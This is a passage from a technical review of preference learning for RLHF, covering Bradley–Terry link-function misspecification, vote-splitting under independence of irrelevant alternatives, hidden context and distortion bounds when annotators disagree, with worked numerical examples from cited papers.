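| 4 | 88.6% | 2.05 | 51% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 2.19 | 27% |

The better response still gets the higher reward in every row, but the fitted rewards change the policy learned with a KL penalty. If β is 1 and the reference policy produces two responses equally often, a true reward gap of 4 should give the worse response a probability of 1.8%, but the fitted gap gives it 11.4%.

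A smaller β can't fully correct this because the gaps shrink by different proportions. Halving β roughly restores the gap of 4, but it also inflates the gap of 0.5 to 0.8.

A fitted reward can also rank responses correctly but rank policies incorrectly. Suppose a policy change removes a serious error on one prompt, a gain of 4, but makes the answers to six other prompts slightly worse, by 0.5 each. The true total reward rises by 1, but the fitted total falls by 0.34, so training would push the policy away from an improvement.

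A wrong link function can even put responses in the wrong order when annotators compare only some of the pairs. If they compare all pairs equally often, the fit ranks responses by Borda score, which gives the right order under any increasing link function. But suppose that in true reward A is 4 above C, B is 3 above C, and D is halfway between B and C. Annotators compare only A with C, B with D, and D with C. The fit puts A 2.05 above C. It puts B 1.12 above D and D 1.12 above C, so B is 2.24 above C. B ranks ahead of A because the fit shrinks the one large gap more than the two small ones.

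A developer who knows that annotators guess at random 20% of the time can fit the curve 0.1 + 0.8σ(d) instead of σ(d). The developer can estimate the guessing rate by including some pairs with an obvious winner, since these annotators will get about 10% of them wrong.

### Predictions from near-certain preferences

A small error in a win rate near 0% or 100% means a large error in the score gap. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (Xu and Kankanhalli, 2024) shows how this error can carry over to predictions for pairs that nobody compared. If A beats B 99% of the time and B beats C 1% of the time, the odds of 99 to 1 and 1 to 99 cancel, and Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 50% of the time. If A instead beats B 99.9% of the time, those odds become 999 to 1, and the prediction for A against C rises to 91%.

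Telling these two cases apart takes a lot of data. With 100 judgments of A against B, A wins every one in 90% of samples if its true win rate is 99.9%, and in 37% of samples if it is 99%. A slightly wrong link function can have the same effect as sampling error. Suppose the true rates are 99.9% for A over B, 1% for B over C and 91% for A over C, and annotators answer at random 1.8% of the time. The first two observed rates are then 99.0% and 1.9%. From these, Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 66% of the time, although annotators comparing A with C directly would choose A 90% of the time.

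Xu and Kankanhalli prove that any smooth, increasing link function that runs from 0% to 100% has this problem somewhere, so switching to Thurstone's normal curve wouldn't remove it. They calculate that if every combination of the two known win rates were equally likely, a small change in the first would change the prediction by more than twice as much in 7% of cases, and by more than ten times as much in 0.3%. A dataset with many lopsided comparisons, such as safe answers against dangerous ones, would produce these cases more often.

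To test whether a trained policy behaves this way, they used DPO to train Llama 3 8B on invented preferences among dogs, cats and birds. In each dataset, the first animal beat the second 99% of the time. The rate at which the second beat the third varied between datasets, and no dataset included comparisons between the first and third. Fairly small changes in the data moved the trained model's preference between the first and third animals from near 0% to near 100%. Some of these jumps occurred where the theory doesn't predict them, which the researchers attribute to the model's existing biases and optimization difficulties. The experiment confirms that such jumps happen but is weaker evidence that the logistic curve causes them.

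Xu and Kankanhalli suggest collecting rankings of three or more responses, because Plackett–Luce is less sensitive by their measure. That measure concerns the probability of a whole ranking. For the same scores, Plackett–Luce and Bradley–Terry give the same probability that A is preferred to C. Rankings do help, because someone who ranks A, B and C has judged A against C directly. But fitting Plackett–Luce to those rankings also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives.

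### Similar responses split the vote

In *RLHF and IIA*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024) show that this assumption can make a reward model prefer what most people dislike. They consider two types of response and two types of annotator. Each annotator wants one type of response and picks at random among the responses of that type.

Suppose 60% of annotators want informative answers and 40% want concise ones. Shown one of each, they choose the informative answer 60% of the time, and the fit correctly gives it the higher reward, by ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41. Now show them three nearly identical informative answers and one concise one. The 60% split evenly, so each informative answer gets 20% of the choices, while the concise answer still gets 40%. Plackett–Luce makes each response's share proportional to e^r, so

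r(concise) − r(informative) = ln(0.4/0.2) = ln 2 = 0.69

The less popular type has the higher reward. (Xu, Dong and colleagues' example has two similar responses against one, which gives ln(4/3), or 0.29.) More annotators would make the estimate more precise but would not change which type has the higher reward. If the reference policy produces the four answers equally often, a policy trained with β = 0.1 produces the concise answer 99.7% of the time.

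This is the red bus–blue bus problem. It differs from the decoy experiments, in which an added option makes a similar one more popular, because here nobody's opinion of the concise answer changes. The fit is wrong because it treats three answers that appeal to the same annotators as three separate competitors.

The researchers also work out when the reversal happens if the reference policy generates the options. Say a share ζ of its responses are of the majority's type, and annotators choose the best of K. With unlimited data, the fitted reward favours the minority's type whenever the majority is smaller than

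(ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

This is the average share of majority-type responses in sets that contain both types. A type gets the higher reward only if annotators choose it more often than its share of the options. With two options, that share is always one half, so the majority's type gets the higher reward. If 80% of the reference policy's responses are of the majority's type, the majority has to exceed 66% for its type to get the higher reward when annotators choose among four options, and 77% when they choose among nine. The reversal is therefore more likely when the reference policy already produces mostly what people want.

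Their experiment used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, with short answers from GPT-3.5 and more informative ones from GPT-4. The researchers also used GPT-4 to simulate annotators, asking it for the best informative answer 70% of the time and the best concise one 30% of the time. It chose a GPT-4 answer in about 70% of cases, regardless of how many GPT-4 answers were in the set. A reward model trained on 800 pairs agreed with about 70% of choices on new pairs. When trained on 800 sets of one GPT-3.5 answer and three GPT-4 answers, it agreed with fewer than half and tended to score the GPT-3.5 answers higher. The theory predicts this result because each GPT-4 answer in such a set would get only about 23% of the choices, while the GPT-3.5 answer would get 30%. The experiment shows that a real network makes the mistake, but it can't show how often ordinary data cause it,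 because the annotators were simulated and the set of options was deliberately lopsided.

### Which query formats are exposed

Xu, Dong and colleagues suggest that splitting a choice among several responses into pairs might help, but don't test it. Whether it helps depends on what the annotator was asked to do. The table applies the 60–40 example to five formats. Annotators who rank all four responses are assumed to put their preferred type first and order the three similar responses at random.

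| What annotators do | How the developer fits the rewards | Informative reward minus concise reward |
|---|---|---|
| Choose between two | Bradley–Terry | +0.41 |
| Choose the best of four | Plackett–Luce | −0.69 |
| Choose the best of four | Bradley–Terry, winner against each loser | −0.69 |
| Rank all four | Bradley–Terry, all six pairs | +0.41 |
| Rank all four | Plackett–Luce, whole ranking | +0.88 |

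Splitting a single choice into pairs doesn't help. When the concise answer wins, it beats three informative answers. When an informative answer wins, it beats the concise answer only once, because its other two wins are over near-copies of itself. The concise type therefore wins an average of 1.2 concise-versus-informative pairs per set and loses 0.6, which again gives ln 2.

A full ranking contains the missing information, because annotators who want an informative answer rank all three informative answers above the concise one. Splitting the ranking into pairs then recovers the correct gap of 0.41. Fitting Plackett–Luce to the whole ranking gets the order right but more than doubles the gap, because it counts each informative answer ranked above the concise one as separate evidence, even though the annotator's type determines all three placements.

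The same problem can arise outside paid annotation. In some products, a language model suggests several replies, a customer-service agent picks one, and the developer records the choice as feedback. If most of the suggestions are variations on one idea, this feedback overstates the quality of a suggestion that differs from the rest.

Some training methods have a similar problem even with pairs. Inclusive learning, which aims for a policy that reflects the range of people's preferences, uses the log-probability of a response under the policy as its reward. Suppose 60% of people prefer one idea and 40% another. The method makes any wording of the first idea 1.5 times as likely as any wording of the second. If each idea has 10 wordings, the policy expresses the first 60% of the time, as intended. If the second has 100 wordings, the policy expresses the first only 13% of the time. Xu, Dong and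 colleagues prove a similar result for sequence likelihood calibration, which trains the policy to make the chosen response more likely than the rejected one by some margin. They expect both methods to favour long answers, which have more possible wordings, but they don't test this on a language model. With pairs, DPO avoids the problem because it divides each response's probability by its probability under the reference policy, so an idea gains nothing from having many wordings.

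### Learning the link function

If the curve is unknown, a developer can try to estimate it along with the scores. *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) starts with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, replaces the logistic curve with the best-fitting curve that never decreases, refits the scores to the new curve, and repeats. On data simulated with a non-logistic curve, this usually improved both the predicted win rates and the ranking. It also improved the ranking in most tests on football, baseball and tennis results. Part of the improvement comes from declaring a tie when the data can't separate two players. Too many rounds cause overfitting, and the procedure may not find the best overall fit. The sports results may also not carry over to RLHF, because players in a league meet many of the same opponents, whereas most responses in an RLHF dataset appear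 in only one comparison.

*Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) applies the idea to language models and, like DPO, does not train a separate reward model. The probability of preferring one response to another still depends only on the difference between their rewards, but it can be any increasing function of that difference. The goal is to find the policy with the highest average reward among those within a fixed KL divergence of the reference policy.

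Overlapping comparisons can reveal reward gaps even when the curve is unknown, because the gaps have to add up. A single win rate is not enough, since a different curve could give the same rate for a larger gap. In the example with 20% random answers, suppose A beats B and B beats C 80.5% of the time, and A beats C 88.6% of the time. The two 80.5% rates correspond to equal gaps, so 88.6% must correspond to twice that gap, whatever the curve. Enough comparisons of this kind determine the whole curve except for the unit of reward. The unit doesn't matter under the KL limit, because doubling both β and every reward gives the same policy.

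Kallus proposes three estimators:

- **Profiled (PSPO).** For each candidate policy, find the increasing curve that best predicts the labels from the policy's implied reward gaps, then choose the policy with the best fit. With enough data this converges to the right policy, but the theorem gives no rate.
- **Orthogonalized (OSPO).** Estimate the curve by a separate regression of labels on implied gaps, and plug it into the likelihood. To a first approximation, errors in the estimated curve don't affect the policy. The policy's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n for simple policy classes and more slowly for richer ones.
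- **Ranking (RSPO).** Compare pairs with other pairs. The implied gap in favour of the first response should be larger in a pair where it won than in a pair where it lost. This needs no estimate of the curve and has the same rate for simple classes. In one richer case that Kallus works out, halving the error takes about 4,000 times as much data, compared with 16 times for OSPO.

All three guarantees, like DPO's, require the policy class to contain the best policy. If it doesn't, each estimator finds its own closest approximation, which may fit the preferences well and still be a poor policy. The data must also cover the responses that the reference policy produces, and the theorems assume that training finds the optimum of each objective.

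The most doubtful assumption is that the same link function applies to every prompt and pair of responses. Annotators probably guess more often about a long proof than about a greeting, so the same reward gap would produce different win rates. Kallus considers a weaker assumption that lets the link function vary as long as the better response wins more than half the time. The comparisons then show which response is better, but generally not by how much when the policy class is flexible.

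In simulations with 1,000 comparisons, Kallus gradually changed the true curve from logistic to one that was nearly flat for small gaps. At the extreme, the better response had a 56% chance of winning at a gap of 1 and a 94% chance at a gap of 2. All the methods did well when the curve was logistic. As it changed, DPO's average reward fell. OSPO did best throughout, and PSPO did worse than OSPO but stayed steady.

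A second experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B on 5,000 pairs of its own responses, using an existing reward model as the true reward and simulating labels from the same family of curves. DPO again did worse as the curve moved away from the logistic. OSPO and PSPO were noisy, and the most stable method was a version of RSPO with a smoother loss, which the theorem doesn't cover. Kallus treats the results as a rough illustration because there were only four runs. They show that DPO suffers when the true curve is far enough from the logistic, but they aren't evidence that human choices follow such a curve, because the labels were simulated.

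### Correcting the preference model with recorded choices

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, drop the reward and score a policy by how often people prefer its responses to the reference policy's. This win rate makes sense for any link function and even for cyclic preferences. Their method, doubly robust preference optimization (DRPO), estimates it using a preference model and an estimate of how likely the reference policy was to produce each recorded response. The preference model predicts the result of any comparison and need not be a Bradley–Terry model.

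DRPO uses the preference model to predict the new policy's win rate. It then corrects this prediction by adding the model's errors on the recorded comparisons, giving more weight to responses that the new policy produces more often than the reference policy did.

A two-response example shows why one ingredient can be wrong. The reference policy produces A and B equally often, A beats B 70% of the time, and the new policy always answers A. Half the time that answer is compared with another A and has a 50% chance of winning. The other half it is compared with B and has a 70% chance, so the new policy's true win rate is 60%.

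| Preference model's rate for A over B | Estimated share of A in the reference policy | Estimated win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 70% (right) | 80% (wrong) | 60% |
| 50% (wrong) | 50% (right) | 60% |
| 50% (wrong) | 80% (wrong) | 56.25% |

In the first row, the preference model's errors average to zero, so it doesn't matter how DRPO weights them. In the second row, the preference model alone would give 50%, and the correction adds the missing 10 percentage points.

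For the trained policy, Xu, Ye and colleagues bound the shortfall in win rate, compared with the best policy in the class, by a constant times

β + √(v/n) + v/n + (error in the reference policy) × (error in the preference model)

where v measures the complexity of the policy class. Because the two errors multiply, two moderate errors can leave a small shortfall, and either one being zero removes the term. A developer who generated the responses with a known model has the reference probabilities exactly, so in theory any preference model would do. Many public datasets mix responses from several models, and then the developer has to estimate those probabilities.

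The guarantee also requires coverage, which is hard to achieve for long responses. If the new policy makes each of 100 tokens 5% more likely, the whole response becomes about 130 times as likely, so a single label on it gets about 130 times the weight. In practice, the researchers cap these weights, which leaves the correction incomplete for the responses whose probability has risen most.

The score also depends on the reference policy. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the reference policy mostly answers B, the highest-scoring policy answers A, even though people prefer C to A.

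Xu, Ye and colleagues first tested the estimate itself on film reviews, where they knew that the true win rate of a trained policy was 68.1%. They replaced the preference model with random numbers, the reference policy with an untuned model, or both. When both were wrong, the error was large and barely shrank beyond 800 comparisons. When either one was right, the error was much smaller, as the theory predicts.

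They then trained policies to summarize Reddit posts, with GPT-4o as the judge. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry preference model beat all seven variants of DPO they tried, with win rates from 57.5% to 98.5%, and also beat standard DPO and reinforcement learning with a reward model. These results are better evidence about errors in the reference policy than about Bradley–Terry, because the reference model was trained on a filtered part of the data. The 98.5% result was against identity preference optimization (IPO), which aims for the same win rate as DRPO and doesn't assume Bradley–Terry either, so a wrong link function can't explain it.

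On Anthropic's dialogue data, where the researchers suspect that the preferences violate Bradley–Terry, the results were closer. DRPO with a Bradley–Terry model won 57% of comparisons against reinforcement learning with the same reward model, but did about as well as DPO. Replacing the Bradley–Terry model with one that can represent cycles gave the best results on held-out prompts from that dataset. On a separate set of general instructions, that version did about as well as DPO variants designed for mislabelled comparisons.

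## Fitting one reward to people who disagree

If annotators each follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly but score responses differently, their pooled choices generally don't follow the model. A single reward fitted to those choices can favour a response that is worse for people on average.

### A narrow win and a large loss

Suppose A is better than B by 2 units for 60% of people and worse by 5 units for the other 40%. The first group chooses A 88.1% of the time and the second chooses it 0.7% of the time, so A wins 53.1% of comparisons overall. But A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 5 = −0.8, so B is better on average.

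Now suppose that everyone in a second population scores A 0.125 above B. A wins 53.1% of comparisons here too. If each person gives one anonymous label, the labels can't distinguish the two populations, however many people take part. A Bradley–Terry fit puts A ahead by 0.125 in both cases. With a KL penalty of strength 0.1 and a reference policy that produces A and B equally often, the trained policy answers A 78% of the time. But in the divided population, the policy with the highest average reward after the penalty would almost never answer A.

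Because the logistic curve flattens at the extremes, A's overall win rate barely reflects how much the second group dislikes it. Members of that group already choose B 99.3% of the time, so if A were worse for them by 50 units instead of 5, its overall win rate would fall only from 53.1% to 52.8%. Asking each person the same question twice would distinguish the two populations. If each person's two answers are independent, people repeat their choice 87% of the time in the divided population and 50% of the time in the uniform one.

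With a third response, the pooled choices can also violate the model itself.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group (60%) | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second group (40%) | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| Average | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |

A beats B 53.1% of the time and B beats C 55.4% of the time, so Bradley–Terry predicts that A beats C 58.5% of the time. The true rate is 54.6%. No increasing link function can fit all three rates, because A beats C less often than B does even though A usually beats B.

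The violation can be too small to notice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally large groups. One group scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and the other scores them 1, 2 and 4. The groups agree on the order, but their pooled choices still don't fit Bradley–Terry. From the other two win rates, the model predicts that the third response beats the first 91.9% of the time, but the true rate is 91.7%. Detecting that gap would take tens of thousands of judgments.

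### What the fitted reward measures

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, their instructions or a momentary error of judgment. They prove that the fitted reward still follows the Borda score whatever the hidden context, as long as annotators compare all pairs equally often.

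In their model, a person always picks the response with the higher utility in the current context. A response's Borda score then equals its average percentile, which is the share of responses it beats in each context, averaged over contexts. Percentiles compress extreme opinions, so a response someone finds excellent may have almost the same percentile as one they find merely good.

They illustrate this with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer answers that leave out Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A few users need that information badly. Answers that include it have higher average utility, but the fitted reward is higher for answers that leave it out.

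The fitted reward ranks responses by average utility under one fairly natural condition. The amounts by which a person's utilities differ from the average must be independent across responses and have the same distribution for each response (with a mild restriction on its shape). The condition fails when some responses divide people more than others do. Siththaranjan and colleagues also construct a case in which the fitted reward gets the order wrong even though the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair.

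Divided opinion can also help a response that nobody likes much. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, three groups of equal size rate summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Second group | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Third group | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

The fit ranks medium summaries first, although they have the lowest average. They beat each of the others only 50.3% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.01. A gap that small would barely change the policy under a KL penalty of ordinary strength, but without a penalty the policy would produce only medium summaries.

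### Looking for hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose a way to detect such disagreement, which they call distributional preference learning. The reward model returns a distribution of possible utilities for each response instead of one number. In the simpler version, this is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the predicted win rate is

P(A beats B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²) )

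where Φ is the cumulative normal function. A second version divides the range of utilities into a fixed set of levels and estimates a probability for each. To summarize a dataset, they compute r², the share of the total variation in utility that comes from differences between the responses' means. A low r² suggests that hidden context matters.

They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some annotators chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The reward model's input didn't include which criterion the annotator had used.

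| Training data | r², normal version | r², version with levels |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the two kinds of comparison lowered r² in both versions. The distributions also helped screen out harmful responses. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts (prompts designed to trick a model into misbehaving). The version with levels did so for 13.4% when each response was scored by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, slightly below the ordinary model's 68.2%.

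There is no obvious threshold for r². The value of r² differed between the two kinds of comparison even when the researchers didn't mix them, and it varied with the version of the method. It also doesn't distinguish disagreement between people from one person's inconsistency, since both count as hidden context. Detecting disagreement doesn't necessarily correct for it either. In the two-group example, A wins more than half of its comparisons, so the normal-distribution version gives A the higher mean whatever standard deviations it learns.

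### Why more anonymous labels don't help

No method can fully solve this problem with anonymous labels. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons with hidden context. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any continuous link function and to randomized algorithms. They let the required number of comparisons depend on the average utilities, but not on how people's utilities are spread around those averages. Even then, no algorithm can beat random guessing by a fixed margin for every population.

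One of their proofs uses a simple trick: multiply everyone's preferences by some number, then add enough indifferent people to bring the average back to where it was. Applied to the two-group example, it gives these populations:

| Indifferent | Prefer A | Prefer B | Average advantage of A | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60%, by 2 | 40%, by 5 | −0.8 | 53.1% |
| 90% | 6%, by 20 | 4%, by 50 | −0.8 | 51.0% |
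| 99% | 0.6%, by 200 | 0.4%, by 500 | −0.8 | 50.1% |

The choices approach coin flips, but B remains better by 0.8 on average. The same construction gives near-random choices in a population where A is better on average. Such data are therefore compatible with either ranking, so an algorithm that usually picks the better option for one population must usually pick the worse one for the other.

The proof requires that preferences can be arbitrarily strong. If utilities have a fixed range, a method can still choose the wrong response, but there may be a limit to how much worse that response is.

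### The price in average utility

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate such limits. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every response and chooses according to

P(A beats B) = σ( β(u(A) − u(B)) )

They call β the temperature, although a higher β makes choices less random. (It is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, which is also written β.) At β = 5, a person choosing between a response worth 1 and a response worth 0 picks the better one 99.3% of the time.

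The distortion of a training method is the worst case, over all populations, of

(highest average utility that any allowed policy achieves) / (average utility of the learned policy)

with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 means the method always finds the best policy, and a distortion of 2 means that people may get only half the utility they could have had. The two-group example fits this setting with β = 5. A is worth 0.4 to the first group and nothing to the second, while B is worth nothing to the first and 1 to the second. The average utilities are 0.24 and 0.40, so a policy that always answers A has a ratio of 1.67.

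The loss comes from the curvature of the link function. If a person's probability of choosing A rose in a straight line with the utility gap, the average over people would depend only on the average gap, and the response that won more often would always be better on average. The logistic curve is steepest for weak preferences, where its slope is 1/4. Its average slope between a gap of zero and the largest possible gap is (σ(β) − 1/2)/β, which is about 0.099 at β = 5. For each unit of utility, a weak preference therefore moves the win rate up to 2.5 times as much as the strongest possible preference. The exact ratio of the two slopes is

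(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each person makes one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below 1.08 at β = 1, 2.53 at β = 5 or 5.00 at β = 10.

The proof uses a population in which every pair of responses is tied. At β = 5, for example, one special response is worth 1 to about 20% of people and 0 to the rest, while each ordinary response is worth 0 to that 20% and 0.1 to everyone else. The special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for the ordinary ones, but it wins only half of its comparisons, so the data can't identify it. With hundreds of responses to choose from, a method will almost certainly miss it and get about 2.5 times less average utility.

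If each person makes several comparisons, patterns in their answers could reveal which response is special. But the same lower bound still applies to any method that rarely picks a response that loses to all the others, including RLHF and Nash learning.

Nash learning achieves the lower bound exactly. Its policy wins at least half the time against every policy within the KL limit, including the one with the highest average utility. By the slope argument, it therefore has at least 1/2.53, or 39%, of that policy's average utility when β is 5.

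RLHF has no such direct guarantee because it ranks responses by how they perform against all the others. Gölz and colleagues' upper bound applies the slope argument twice, once for each response's comparisons with the rest, which squares the factor. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in their analysis, which assumes the policy can represent any distribution over responses.

| Method | No KL limit | With a KL limit | Correlated choice of pairs |
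|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and DPO | between about β and β²/4 for large β (3.5 to 6.4 at β = 5) | grows at least exponentially with β | unbounded |
| Nash learning | about β/2 for large β (2.5 at β = 5) | the same | the same |
| Lower bound for any method, one comparison per person | about β/2 for large β (2.5 at β = 5) | the same | the same |

Nash learning has the better guarantee, but it doesn't solve the two-group problem. If A and B are the only responses and there is no KL limit, it always answers A, because A wins 53% of the time. A method that answered B instead would give the wrong answer for the uniform population.

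### How a KL limit and the choice of pairs make it worse

A KL limit can force RLHF to choose between two responses that annotators have rarely compared with each other. The following utilities give an example, again with β = 5.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.194 | 0.030 | 0.970 |

C is by far the best, but if the reference policy almost never produces it and the KL limit keeps it rare, the policy has to choose between A and B. In direct comparisons, A beats B 71% of the time. But C beats A 96.8% of the time and B only 96.4% of the time, because the 3% strongly prefer B to C. If C appears in the data more than about 110 times as often as A or B, the comparisons with C outweigh the direct ones and the fit gives B a higher reward than A. The policy then moves to B, whose average utility is less than a sixth of A's.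 Gölz and colleagues use a similar population to prove that the distortion can grow exponentially with β.

The example works only if the comparison data look very different from the reference policy's own responses. Developers often sample the compared responses from that policy, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion can be in that case.

The unbounded result doesn't need a KL limit. It assumes that the choice of one response in a pair affects which other response appears with it. To see how this can go wrong, take three equally large groups and a chain of responses. Each new response takes all the utility from the group that liked the previous response best, and gives each of the other two groups slightly less than half of that amount. With β = 5, the chain starts like this:

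| Response | Utility for each group | Average | Win rate against the previous response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.333 | – |
| 2 | 0, 0.49, 0.49 | 0.325 | 50.9% |
| 3 | 0.21, 0, 0.70 | 0.305 | 52.3% |
| 4 | 0.51, 0.29, 0 | 0.265 | 55.0% |

Each response in the chain beats the one before it because two of the three groups gain and only one loses, but the average utility keeps falling towards zero. Once the utilities are close to zero, all three groups would prefer the first response to the last, so the population has a majority cycle. If annotators almost only compare neighbouring responses, the fitted rewards rise along the chain and the policy learns to give the last response. The data contain too few direct comparisons of the first and last responses to correct the fit.

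The unbounded ratio is less alarming than it sounds because the average utility falls more and more slowly. At β = 5, it takes a chain of more than 200 responses to reach a ratio of 10. Still, pairs are often chosen unevenly. Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena fits a Bradley–Terry model to users' votes and selects new and highly ranked models more often, so its ranking could be sensitive to which models are paired.

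### Different answers for different groups

These lower bounds assume that everyone gets responses from the same policy. In the two-group example, a system that gave A to the first group and B to the second would reach an average utility of 0.64, while the best single response gives 0.40. Chatbots with user accounts often have information that would make this tailoring possible, such as settings or saved instructions.

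*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the Nash learning guarantee to such systems. The method needs only one comparison from each person, along with that person's group memberships. It learns a policy that depends on those memberships and, given enough data, guarantees that the distortion is no worse than the optimal factor for every group at once. Each group's distortion is measured against the best single policy for that group.

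The guarantee is easy to get if nobody belongs to more than one group, because the developer can run Nash learning separately for each group. But a person may be both a student and a parent, and those two groups may want different things. Training a separate policy for every combination of ten groups could require 1,024 policies, each with little data. Brodkey and colleagues instead learn one policy for all of them, and the number of comparisons needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups. That number is also inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group, so including a small group still requires many comparisons.

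Brodkey and colleagues prove that if group membership reveals nothing about preferences, knowing someone's groups doesn't improve the best possible factor, which is still 2.53 at β = 5. But they prove a much better bound for groups whose members want similar things. A group's shortfall is how much less utility its members get, on average, from the group's best policy than from their own favourite responses. With enough data, the group's loss is at most the shortfall times the amount by which the optimal factor exceeds one. At β = 5 and a shortfall of 0.05, the loss is at most 0.08. If all members share a favourite that the KL limit allows, the loss vanishes.

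In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the method learned from one simulated comparison per person. For the group that did worst, average utility fell short of the optimum by a factor of 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning with a single policy. Even the single policy came much closer to the optimum than its worst-case guarantee, although choosing among four coffees is far easier than choosing among a language model's possible responses.

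### Whether the worst cases are common

The populations in these proofs are artificial, and a distortion bound doesn't predict the loss in a typical population. Shirali and colleagues offer some evidence from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's utilities from the answers it chose. They found that sampling the answers unevenly could change the Borda ranking, and so the order of the fitted rewards, for 20% of the questions. It could change the top answer for 9%. For half of the questions where the ranking could change, moving less than 23% of the samples from some answers to others was enough.

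For the other 80%, the ranking doesn't depend on how a developer samples the pairs. This is fairly reassuring, though those rankings may still not match average utility. The calculation also treats everyone with the same political leaning as identical, so it misses any disagreement among them.

A second test is closer to RLHF. Shirali and colleagues relabelled Anthropic's dialogue data with the preferences of three simulated groups, who liked long, short and medium-length text. An ordinary reward model trained on anonymous labels from all three agreed with the average utility on 89.6% of test pairs. With labels on which all three groups agreed, a method designed to recover the average reached 93.9%. DPO scored 67.4% with the anonymous labels and 71.7% with the unanimous ones. Disagreement therefore lowered both scores by about four percentage points, much less than the difference between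 the reward model and DPO. However, the groups differed only in the length they preferred, and disagreements about politics or safety may be harder to average.

The distortion ratio can also make a loss look larger or smaller, depending on what counts as zero utility. In the two-group example, the average utilities are 0.24 and 0.40, a ratio of 1.67. If any coherent answer were worth an extra 0.6 to everyone, people would make the same choices, but the averages would be 0.84 and 1.00, a ratio of 1.19. In Gölz and colleagues' tied population, the ratio approaches 2.53 only as the average utility of every response approaches zero. At β = 5, the largest absolute loss in populations of that form is about 0.21 on the scale from 0 to 1, and the ratio at that point is close to 2. Gölz and colleagues consider the guarantee for Nash learning quite reasonable, and give the example of people who, 1%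 of the time, pick the worst response over the best, for whom the distortion is 2.34.

### Whether to maximize the average

Shirali and colleagues defend average utility partly on technical grounds. Comparisons reveal the gaps between one person's utilities but not their overall level, so adding a constant to all of someone's utilities shouldn't change the ranking. They prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of people's utilities have this property, and equal weights are the natural choice. This rules out maximizing the utility of the worst-off person, which depends on the unknown levels. But fairness still matters even when it is hard to measure. Shirali and colleagues accept that the choice is social and political, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight. Gölz and colleagues likewise call high average utility necessary but not sufficient.

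Averaging also gives people with extreme preferences a lot of influence. This seems right in the admissions example, because the grant matters so much to the students who need it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that it could be dangerous elsewhere. If a small group badly wants a chatbot to insult its opponents, the compression in the Borda score is a useful safeguard.

A harder problem is that Bradley–Terry measures each person's preferences relative to how randomly that person chooses. Someone who feels mildly but answers carefully can look the same as someone who feels strongly but answers carelessly. Gölz and colleagues avoid this by assuming that everyone has the same β. In the two-group example, suppose the second group cares no more about the choice than the first but answers two and a half times as consistently. Its 5 units then represent the same strength of feeling as the first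 group's 2. On a common scale, A's average advantage is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 2 = 0.4, so the majority's choice is better on average.

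## Guarantees that use information about who made each comparison

If people disagree, no method can reliably recover their average utility from anonymous comparisons. A developer can learn more by recording who made each comparison, asking each person several questions, or showing them more than two responses at a time.

### What a choice among three reveals

Raheja and Pochhi state that pairwise comparisons are not enough to identify hidden types of annotator, and that doing so requires rankings of three or more responses. They credit the result to Qin and colleagues, but the paper they cite is *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, by Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025).

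In the paper's model, each person's reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the weights vary from person to person. Each person compares one pair, choosing according to Bradley–Terry. Suppose half the people have weights w and the other half have −w. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever w is, just as it would if nobody had any preference.

Choices among three responses can tell these populations apart. Suppose the responses have a single feature with values 1, 0 and −1, and half the people give it a weight of 2 while the other half give it −2. The responses then get 44%, 12% and 44% of the choices, whereas each would get a third if everyone were indifferent.

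Chidambaram and colleagues restate a 2012 theorem from economics, by Fox and colleagues, under which such choices determine the whole distribution of weights. It has four conditions:

- Each person chooses among at least three responses.
- The features of every response vary freely in all directions around zero.
- People's weights are independent of the questions they get.
- Extreme weights are rare enough that the distribution's moments don't grow too fast.

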